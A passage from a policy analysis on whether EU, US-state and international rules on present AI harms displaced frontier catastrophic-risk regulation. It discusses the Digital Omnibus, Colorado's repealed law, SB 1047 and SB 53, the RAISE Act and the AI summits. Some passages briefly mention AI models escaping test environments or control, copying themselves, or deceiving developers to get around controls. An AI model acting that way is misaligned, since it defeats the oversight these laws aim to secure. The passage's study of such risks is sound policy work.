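Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April 2026 and reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the final text, the rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators fixed these dates, whereas the Commission had proposed a countdown that would start once it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with the same dates as the latest the rules could take effect.

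The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments to the EU AI Act neither suspend nor defer the duties on general-purpose models. Enforcement went ahead on schedule, as the Commission confirmed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The delay matters to job applicants, but it does not apply to developers of models that might help someone make a virus. Under the old timetable, the maker of a new CV screener would have had to check its training data for bias from August 2026. Now a company can release a screener in November 2027 without meeting the high-risk rules, and private employers can keep using it afterwards. The rules apply to a system sold before the deadline only if its maker later changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

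The changes for industry were narrower than "removing industrial AI" suggests. Legislators moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to that law, which must apply by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and medical devices, the Commission can waive individual requirements of the Act where another EU law already gives equal protection.

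EU legislators delayed the high-risk rules and protected the model rules. If present harms had priority for the EU's limited capacity, as the reverse claim suggests, legislators should have done the opposite. Their choice counts against the view that European regulators put preventing discrimination ahead of preventing catastrophe, at least in 2026.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the two sets of rules started from different positions. The model duties had applied since August 2025, so legislators could keep them by doing nothing. The high-risk rules were about to take effect without the standards companies needed in order to comply. The regulation and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* both explain the delay by saying that companies should have standards and guidance before the requirements begin. None of these official accounts says that the EU postponed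 the rules on hiring tools to free people for work on pathogens.

Legislators remained interested in present harms. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. They also let more companies use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to look for bias. Parliament and the Council were willing to act quickly on a present harm when they could ban it without waiting for ten unfinished standards.

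On 6 May, the day before the deal, Parliament's internal market committee also debated the cybersecurity risks of frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and members urged the Commission to act, according to Agence Europe. This was only one debate, but it is some evidence that the committee's work on consumer protection had not kept it from considering frontier risks.

A more careful proponent of the reverse claim could accept all this and say that the damage came earlier, when officials spent 2024 and 2025 preparing rules that most companies won't have to follow until the end of 2027. The postponement doesn't refute this argument, and it doesn't make up for the lost time, because the work continues. A law meant to simplify the Act has set new deadlines for the Commission. By September 2027 it must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws, decide which requirements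 to lift for which products, and issue guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

### One pool of staff or two?

Whether that work takes staff from frontier oversight depends on who does it. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. For example, a Danish authority would deal with a Danish start-up that sold a biased CV screener. Cutting that authority's inspectors would not give the Commission's AI Office anyone who could test a model's knowledge of virology. On this reading, the two kinds of regulation have seldom competed for staff, and a country that is slow to appoint its regulator weakens protection for job applicants with no benefit to other oversight.

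The division has never been complete, since the AI Office also writes guidance on high-risk systems and coordinates the national authorities. The 2026 amendments weaken it further by giving the office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a frontier developer sells a CV screener built on its own model, complaints about it will generally go to the office.

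The November 2025 proposal is the best evidence for the view that the two jobs compete. In it, the Commission estimated that it needed the equivalent of 53 full-time staff to supervise these systems and run a testing programme for companies, more than the 36 people Stan counted in the evaluation unit. The Commission expected to recruit 38 and to find the other 15 among the AI Office's existing staff, but it described those staff as "fully allocated" to putting the Act into practice, so moving them would leave some of that work undone.

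The proposal doesn't say which units the 15 staff would come from. Five would be contract staff with legal and procedural skills, five would be officials whose work the proposal doesn't describe, three would set up the testing programme, and two would handle computer systems and administration. The AI Safety unit would lose more than a third of its people if all 15 came from there, but nobody if they came from the units that fund research. The estimate also comes from the Commission's first draft, and legislators changed the office's new responsibilities before adopting the law.

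The Commission put the cost of supervising present uses at about €11.9 million to the end of 2027 and planned to take most of it from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for developing and using AI. So in the one case where the budget is visible, most of the money was to come from promoting AI rather than from frontier oversight.

At the end of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. The number matches the proposal, so these are probably the same posts, intended mainly for finished AI systems and not for the models underneath. The distinction may matter less in practice, because the Commission expected the new staff to deal with autonomous agents and wanted to combine their work with model evaluation. For example, someone who investigates a coding agent because it leaked personal data may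 also discover that it can get out of its test environment.

Until the summer of 2026, the record better fits the view that the two kinds of work drew on separate pools of staff and time. The Commission was slow to fill posts in the AI Office, and most of the high-risk work fell to standards bodies and national authorities. From now on, the two are more likely to compete for staff and time inside the AI Office. For instance, when a national authority asks the office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has four months to say whether it will. Examining a model that a company uses only in-house has no comparable deadline, and busy officials tend to do the work with a deadline first.

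The most direct remedy is to hire more staff. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news summary. The amending regulation says the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it sets no number and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

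## In the United States, have laws on discrimination and consumer harm displaced frontier-safety laws?

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so most American AI law comes from the states. In 2023 and 2024, state legislators focused on biased decisions by AI systems. Colorado enacted the first broad state AI law, which addressed discrimination, but repealed it two years later, before it took effect. California's law on catastrophic risk has been in force since January 2026.

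### The bills that states wrote first

Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024) reviewed the main bills of those two years in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. Legislators most often proposed to regulate AI in "consequential decisions", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. They usually wanted to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas that civil rights law already covered. Rice and colleagues present rules for frontier models as an alternative that some legislators tried. Their review supports the view that states gave frontier risks less attention, but it doesn't explain why.

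Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, is the main example. It applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that its output helped someone make the decision and could change the result. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. An employer using AI to screen CVs would have needed a risk-management programme, an impact assessment, and notices telling applicants about the system.

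The act would not have addressed a language model that could help someone make a virus, because advice on virology isn't a decision about anybody's job or loan. This is the gap described in premise 1(b), and in Colorado it follows from what legislators were trying to prevent.

But the act never took effect. Polis complained about its complexity when he signed it, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from the privacy group EPIC, reports that attempts to rewrite the act in 2025 failed. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which both houses had passed by large majorities.

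The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the compulsory risk programmes and impact assessments. An employer must still tell applicants if it uses a tool that materially influences its decisions. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state takes action.

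The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but it is unclear when the state will enforce it. A federal court, with the attorney general's agreement, barred the state from acting on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days afterwards. The order also covers the replacement law, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, still asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year, because a statement of intent doesn't bind the office later.

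New York City's older law on hiring tools, from 2021, did take effect, but employers have largely ignored it. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers that found only 18 had posted the required audit reports. American laws on algorithmic discrimination have therefore produced few working protections. They could still have used up legislators' time, since a law takes about as long to write whether or not it succeeds.

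### Dean Ball's objection is about cost

The best-known attack on these bills came from Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) listed twelve states that were considering bills much like Colorado's. He showed that Virginia's bill copied some exemptions from the EU's AI Act almost word for word, including one for systems that "perform a narrow procedural task".

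Ball objects mainly to cost and overreach, not to neglect of catastrophic risk. He thought a small business that used ChatGPT to sort CVs might have to write a risk-management plan and an impact assessment, although nobody could say for certain because Colorado's task force couldn't agree on what "substantial factor" should mean. He cited a European estimate that the AI Act would normally add 5–15% to a company's AI spending, and argued that American costs could be higher because the bills also exposed developers to lawsuits.

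He weighed this against benefits that he considered modest. A *Washington Post* survey of police departments had found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition, and people who suffer discrimination can already sue under civil rights law. The right to sue is weaker protection than it sounds, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her CV is unlikely to sue over it. The notices in these bills were meant to solve that problem.

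A legislature that took Ball's advice would have passed fewer AI laws, but his argument doesn't imply that it would have turned to pathogens instead. His history of the bills better supports the claim that discrimination laws displaced frontier-safety laws. He says discrimination became perhaps the hottest subject in AI policy between about 2015 and 2022, before ChatGPT changed people's idea of what AI could be, and that state legislators were still working from that agenda in 2025.

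Ball also explains how the bills came to be so similar. Many of their sponsors sat on the steering committee of a working group that the Future of Privacy Forum had helped to convene, and the bills often used identical language. The forum denies coordinating them, and Ball's evidence is circumstantial. If he is right, though, legislators wrote about discrimination partly because a draft on discrimination was available. That would be a kind of crowding out, but campaigners on frontier risk could overcome it by circulating a good draft of their own.

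Few of the bills on Ball's list became law. Virginia's governor vetoed the state's bill in March 2025, and Texas replaced its bill with a much narrower law aimed mostly at deliberate misuse. No state copied Colorado's act that year.

### Why did Newsom veto SB 1047?

California's SB 1047 is the central case because the legislature passed it and only the governor's veto stopped it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms and to be able to shut down every such model they controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety. Companies that rented out computing power for training would have had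 duties too, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the scheme.

The bill about catastrophe passed 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Assembly Bill 2930, a bill against discrimination in automated decisions that resembled Colorado's, died in the same session. So in the state where most leading AI companies are based, the bill about catastrophe got further than the bill about bias, and work on the bias bill did not use up the time legislators needed to pass the other.

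Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) includes an argument that a proponent of use-based regulation could have made. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", helped to make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

Colorado and the EU decided which systems were high-risk by how they were used, an approach that makes little sense for the dangers SB 1047 addressed. The model that helps someone make a virus may be an ordinary chatbot on a laptop. It makes no decisions about anyone and handles no sensitive data. A bill rewritten to meet Newsom's objection would not have covered that chatbot until someone deployed it in a hospital or a bank, even though where it is deployed has no effect on whether it can explain how to culture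 a pathogen.

He also contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed in the previous 30 days, which dealt with "specific, known risks" such as deepfakes. Taken at face value, the letter is the best American evidence for premise 1(b), because in it a governor judged a law about models by the standards of laws about uses and rejected it.

There are good reasons not to take Newsom's passage about high-risk environments at face value. It is an argument for covering fewer situations, but his other main criticism was that the bill overlooked smaller models and so could give the public a false sense of security, which is a reason to cover more models. No single amendment would have addressed both criticisms, and Newsom didn't propose one. He also agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

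Newsom began his argument in the letter with a different concern, that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month, he had said at a Salesforce conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. Start-ups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the opponents.

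Newsom's later behaviour reveals more than the letter or the speech. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a frontier bill that, like the one he vetoed, applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the second bill, SB 53, as the first law of its kind on frontier AI. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious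 crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Companies with frontier models and annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. When they release a frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

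SB 53 leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that companies had disliked most, the general duty of reasonable care and the requirement to be able to shut a model down. Each company chooses its own thresholds for danger, and the state mainly checks that it publishes them and keeps its commitments. SB 53 also drew on a report by experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, so it partly answered his complaint about evidence.

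If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because it ignored high-risk uses, he should have vetoed SB 53 for the same reason. The difference in what the two bills required of companies better explains why he vetoed one and signed the other. His objection about deployment looks more like a justification than the reason. It was still a useful justification because by 2024 people in government were used to thinking of AI risk as a matter of hiring, lending and sensitive data. The argument to "regulate the applications and not the technology" had been useful in Brussels in the same way.

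His decisions on present harms in 2025 support the same conclusion. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes SB 53 alongside the other AI bills that reached him. He signed one on companion chatbots but vetoed SB 7, which would have required human oversight when employers used software to discipline or dismiss workers. If his 2024 decisions suggest displacement, his 2025 decisions partly suggest the opposite. Business groups had lobbied against the vetoed bill in both years.

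People who worked on present harms did not obstruct SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the bill's supporters as a large coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic. One of its three sponsors was Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The opponents were the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended.

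New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature had passed a tougher version in June, and Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Both states passed these laws while legislators across the country were introducing many bills on chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions. The laws came late and require little, which is a fair point in favor of displacement, but in both states the record links the delay and the weak duties to resistance from companies and from governors worried about the industry.

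### How many models fall below 10^26?

A more serious weakness of both laws emerged in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. California counts that training too, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

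Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, the number of operations is:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^25

This model is at nearly ten times the computation threshold for the EU's strict tier, but it isn't a frontier model under California's law. If the company adds reinforcement learning worth another 5% of the computation, the total rises to just over 1.008 × 10^26 and California's law applies, although the model may be only slightly more dangerous.

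A company with one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer. One commenter on that LessWrong post thinks Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But the main duties concern frontier models, so for a Claude model below the threshold, Anthropic needn't publish a transparency report, summarise the risks of using it internally or report an incident, although the law encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models.

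Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, argues in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone has already left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. The threshold may not be the only obstacle, since most kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these. The remaining kind requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

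Companies learned to get more capability from the same computation, so a threshold that looked high in 2024 became too high to cover many strong models. Laws on discrimination did not cause this part of the problem. Newsom was right to warn about smaller models, though he later signed a law with the same flaw. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains models more efficiently.

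### "Woke AI"

Premise 1(d) of the reverse claim is that present harms tie AI regulation to one side of politics, so that the other side also rejects measures against catastrophe. In the United States, conservatives use the label "woke AI" for models that developers have supposedly adjusted to favour progressive views on race and gender. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies not to buy such models.

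The strongest case for the mechanism is an earlier one, the executive order President Biden signed in October 2023, which dealt with both kinds of harm. It directed agencies to combat algorithmic discrimination and required developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order for hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, including the reporting requirement for frontier models.

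The platform's wording shows that diversity politics was part of the motive. It's much less clear that a separate order on catastrophic risk would have survived. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions that day, on subjects from climate to immigration, and the platform's other objection, about innovation, would have applied equally to safety tests.

The Trump administration dropped fairness from its work on AI risk but kept some of the work on weapons and cyberattacks. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. It also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration had renamed from the AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for national-security risks. In Congress, Republican Josh Hawley co-sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation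 Act with a Democrat, which suggests that Republicans do not see all AI safety as a progressive cause.

The association has hurt state laws more. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. His main example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results, but the task force could challenge other kinds of AI laws too. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 again singled out Colorado's ban, two months after the state had repealed it.

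Colorado's law on bias gave federal officials a convenient example for a campaign that could also remove state laws on catastrophic risk, which is a fair drawback to count against it. But the administration had commercial reasons to want one national rule, and technology companies had asked for one. Ball expected laws like Colorado's to make federal preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws) less likely. He thought members of Congress from states with such laws would be reluctant to take power away from those states, which would protect frontier-safety laws too.

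### Washington in 2026

In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burdened AI development. It also opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI. States could keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children. For frontier models, the White House asked mainly that national-security agencies have enough expertise to understand them.

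If Congress had passed such a law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been at much greater risk than ordinary consumer protection laws, because they regulate how companies develop models. This fits the reverse claim quite well, since protections for children would have survived while rules on catastrophic risk fell. But the framework also threatened laws on algorithmic discrimination, and the administration justified it by the need to win a technological race, not by arguing that protecting children left no room for anything else.

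By September, executives at the frontier companies were asking for rules themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied on television that the companies were responsible for AI safety and warned about competition from China (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The White House later issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Anthropic's chief executive, recommended placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

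That executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for a federal law at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and auditing, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Under a speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it judged too dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause.

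Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself. In *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), the conservative news site The Patriot Post likewise asked who would gain most from the rules. In October, Sacks had attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

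Sacks has a point about the compute threshold. As computation gets cheaper, more companies will pass any fixed threshold, so one low enough to cover an efficient frontier model will eventually cover models that are no longer near the frontier. A revenue minimum like California's would exempt small companies. His objections include no complaint about discrimination law or diversity, though premise 1(d) would lead us to expect one.

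Some people who fear catastrophe think the plan is far too weak. As a first step, Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for AI research for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The hardest part of any federal bill will probably be preemption of state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about frontier rules but thinks Congress could override the states on matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Such a bargain would give up state laws on present harms to keep state laws on catastrophe,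 which is the kind of crowding out that critics of extinction talk have long feared. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027 according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, will have to decide whether to accept a bargain like this.

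## Did international summits drop catastrophic risk for a broader agenda?

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. None produced a treaty, but each ended with a declaration. Only the first two declarations mention catastrophic risks. As the agenda became broader, the focus on investment grew the most, and the language on bias and privacy disappeared along with the language on catastrophe.

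### What governments signed

Britain called the first summit, in November 2023, to discuss frontier models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures of control. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also wrote that fairness, bias and privacy needed attention, and called all these issues "critically important".

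They promised only to study frontier risks together, write their own policies, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024. Ten of the countries and the EU, but not China, also issued *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a side statement with leading AI companies about working together on tests.

The agenda widened at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the EU made innovation and "inclusivity" goals alongside safety, and called for gender diversity and environmentally sustainable AI. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces the summit's three texts. If a broader agenda crowds out catastrophic risk, the passages on that risk should have become vaguer.

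The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more specific statement. They described models that could help terrorists and other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. Tegmark complained in Seoul that a broader idea of safety had displaced extinction, which fits the declaration much better than the ministers' statement.

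The Paris statement of February 2025 does not include the thresholds. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign. The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They launched an incubator for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and welcomed another observatory on AI's energy use.

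The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits without repeating any of the dangers described there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". Present harms received little more attention. The signatories listed human rights, gender equality and consumer protection among subjects for "global reflection", but the words "bias", "discrimination" and "privacy" don't appear in the statement.

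The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the most support and the least content on risk. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The text covers seven themes, including skills, access to computing, science and energy efficiency. On danger, it recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and points to voluntary measures led by industry. It doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, and it doesn't mention bias, privacy or human rights either. The initiatives it lists, such as a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI, are voluntary.

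### Complaints from both camps about Paris

In a statement from Anthropic, Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead in the technology, AI's security risks, and its effects on jobs and the economy. The security risks included terrorists using models to make weapons and models pursuing goals nobody intended. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which until then had been voluntary. But he listed national advantage first, so he was not simply asking for a return to Bletchley's agenda.

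Yoshua Bengio said the science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). He had just coordinated the first *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley had initiated. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. Participants had to arrange their own sessions on security threats in hotels around the city.

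The companies' promises from Seoul were also neglected. Many companies had published safety frameworks as agreed, but at the summit they showed new products and none presented its framework, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* partly blames the organisers, who left follow-up on the promises out of the programme.

People who work on present harms were just as unhappy. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies (2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*) that the statement didn't adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, complained that the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. The directors of AlgorithmWatch, whose staff had signed the 2023 brief on general-purpose AI, also thought the summit had missed its opportunity.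 Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, welcomed the attention to sustainability but objected to spending billions on ever larger models that mostly benefit a few companies.

Present harms do not seem to have pushed catastrophe off the agenda, since these people would then have been pleased, and they were not. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose concern is extreme risk, likewise wrote that discussions of current harms were "also notably muted".

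Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, comes closer to the reverse claim. He argues that the Paris statement split the international community by focusing on the wrong issues. He notes that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had joined the Bletchley declaration but did not join the Paris statement. He is probably right that the United States did not sign because of the wording on diversity. Britain objected for different reasons, as it wanted more clarity about global governance and more on national security.

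The New Delhi summit is a rough test of this explanation. The drafters left out the language on diversity and human rights, and the United States and Britain both signed. Catastrophic risk still didn't return to the text, and the American delegation had reportedly opposed mentioning it in Paris too.

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a more careful argument for keeping the subjects apart. He thinks that a summit covering extreme risk, social harms and faster growth together would increase tension between the groups involved and produce weak results on every subject. Seoul is a counterexample, because ministers covered a wide range of subjects and still wrote precisely about weapons and loss of control. But only about 30 governments had to agree on the Bletchley and Seoul texts, while France invited more than 100 countries. CSIS says this made consensus much harder, and Galissaire says such drafting often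 ends in platitudes. The number of governments involved may partly explain the vagueness about both kinds of harm.

### The case for a wider agenda

The French organisers had planned the change long before the Paris summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote in July that France had "deprioritized" the risks discussed at Bletchley to promote its own vision of AI governance. That was four months before Donald Trump won the US presidential election, so his administration can't have been the original cause.

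Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, kept safety as one of five themes. In an article before the event, she defended the other four partly by pointing to AI's rapidly growing energy use. She wanted governments to reconcile innovation with national sovereignty and with social and environmental responsibility. The agenda didn't mention losing control of AI, and she said there was no evidence of that risk yet.

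This argument is about whether the risk is real, not whether there was time to discuss it. It is weak, though, because France had joined the ministers in Seoul who asked for more data on advanced AI agents, and a shortage of evidence was a good reason to continue that work.

Ursula von der Leyen (2025) defended the summit's agenda in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, telling delegates that earlier summits had already built a consensus on safety and that this one was "focused on action". Her defence would have been more convincing if that action had included the thresholds planned in Seoul.

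Governments without large AI companies had better reasons to want a different agenda. Only three African countries joined the Bletchley declaration, while twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A government whose people can't afford computing power may reasonably care more about getting it than about testing models built in California. In the New Delhi declaration, India and the other signatories wrote that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits. Fortune (2026) reported that many had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI and keep a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of the gains.

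Access to AI differs from protection against it, though both are often called inclusion. Cheaper computing for Kenyan start-ups does not help a Kenyan whose loan application a lender's software has wrongly rejected. At one New Delhi session, covered in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact*, speakers tried to widen the idea of AI safety to include the exploitation of people who label training data and the exclusion of tribal languages from AI systems. The declaration mentions neither problem. The wider agenda that governments adopted was mostly about sharing AI's benefits, so it gives little support to the claim that a focus on present harms crowds out preparation for catastrophic risk.

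### Investment and competitiveness

The largest commitments in Paris were financial. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Von der Leyen announced another €200 billion for Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission was to add the other €50 billion. The signatories' commitments on inclusion and jobs were limited to an incubator and some observatories.

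Leaders' private conversations seem to have centred on investment. OpenAI executives told Axios that heads of government were more interested in getting data centres built than in discussing safety. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and warned other countries against burdensome regulation. When Macron described a European model for AI, he named intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS notes that he left out safety and fundamental rights, both of which had been central to European policy since the Commission's 2020 white paper.

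*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces a similar change in the G7 through nearly a decade of its statements. In 2018, G7 leaders promised to encourage companies to address "gender and other biases" along with security and misuse. This concern about bias didn't stop the group from later taking up catastrophic risk. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which covered tests for biological threats and for models that might replicate themselves.

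The G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity doesn't contain the word "safety", and it largely left out present harms too. Kraus attributes the change to the Trump administration's influence, competition between countries, pressure from industry, and AI's growing record of success. He finds the same shift at NATO, which in 2025 wrote of a need to "win the technology adoption race".

His account does partly support premise 1(d), that present harms tie AI regulation to one side of politics. The G7 code also covered misinformation, diversity and climate change, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan criticised codes of conduct that "promote cultural agendas". Kraus suggests that officials who dislike those subjects may come to distrust every international discussion of AI risk. Such distrust could have made an American veto more likely, but it can't explain why France had already lost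 interest.

### New names for the safety institutes

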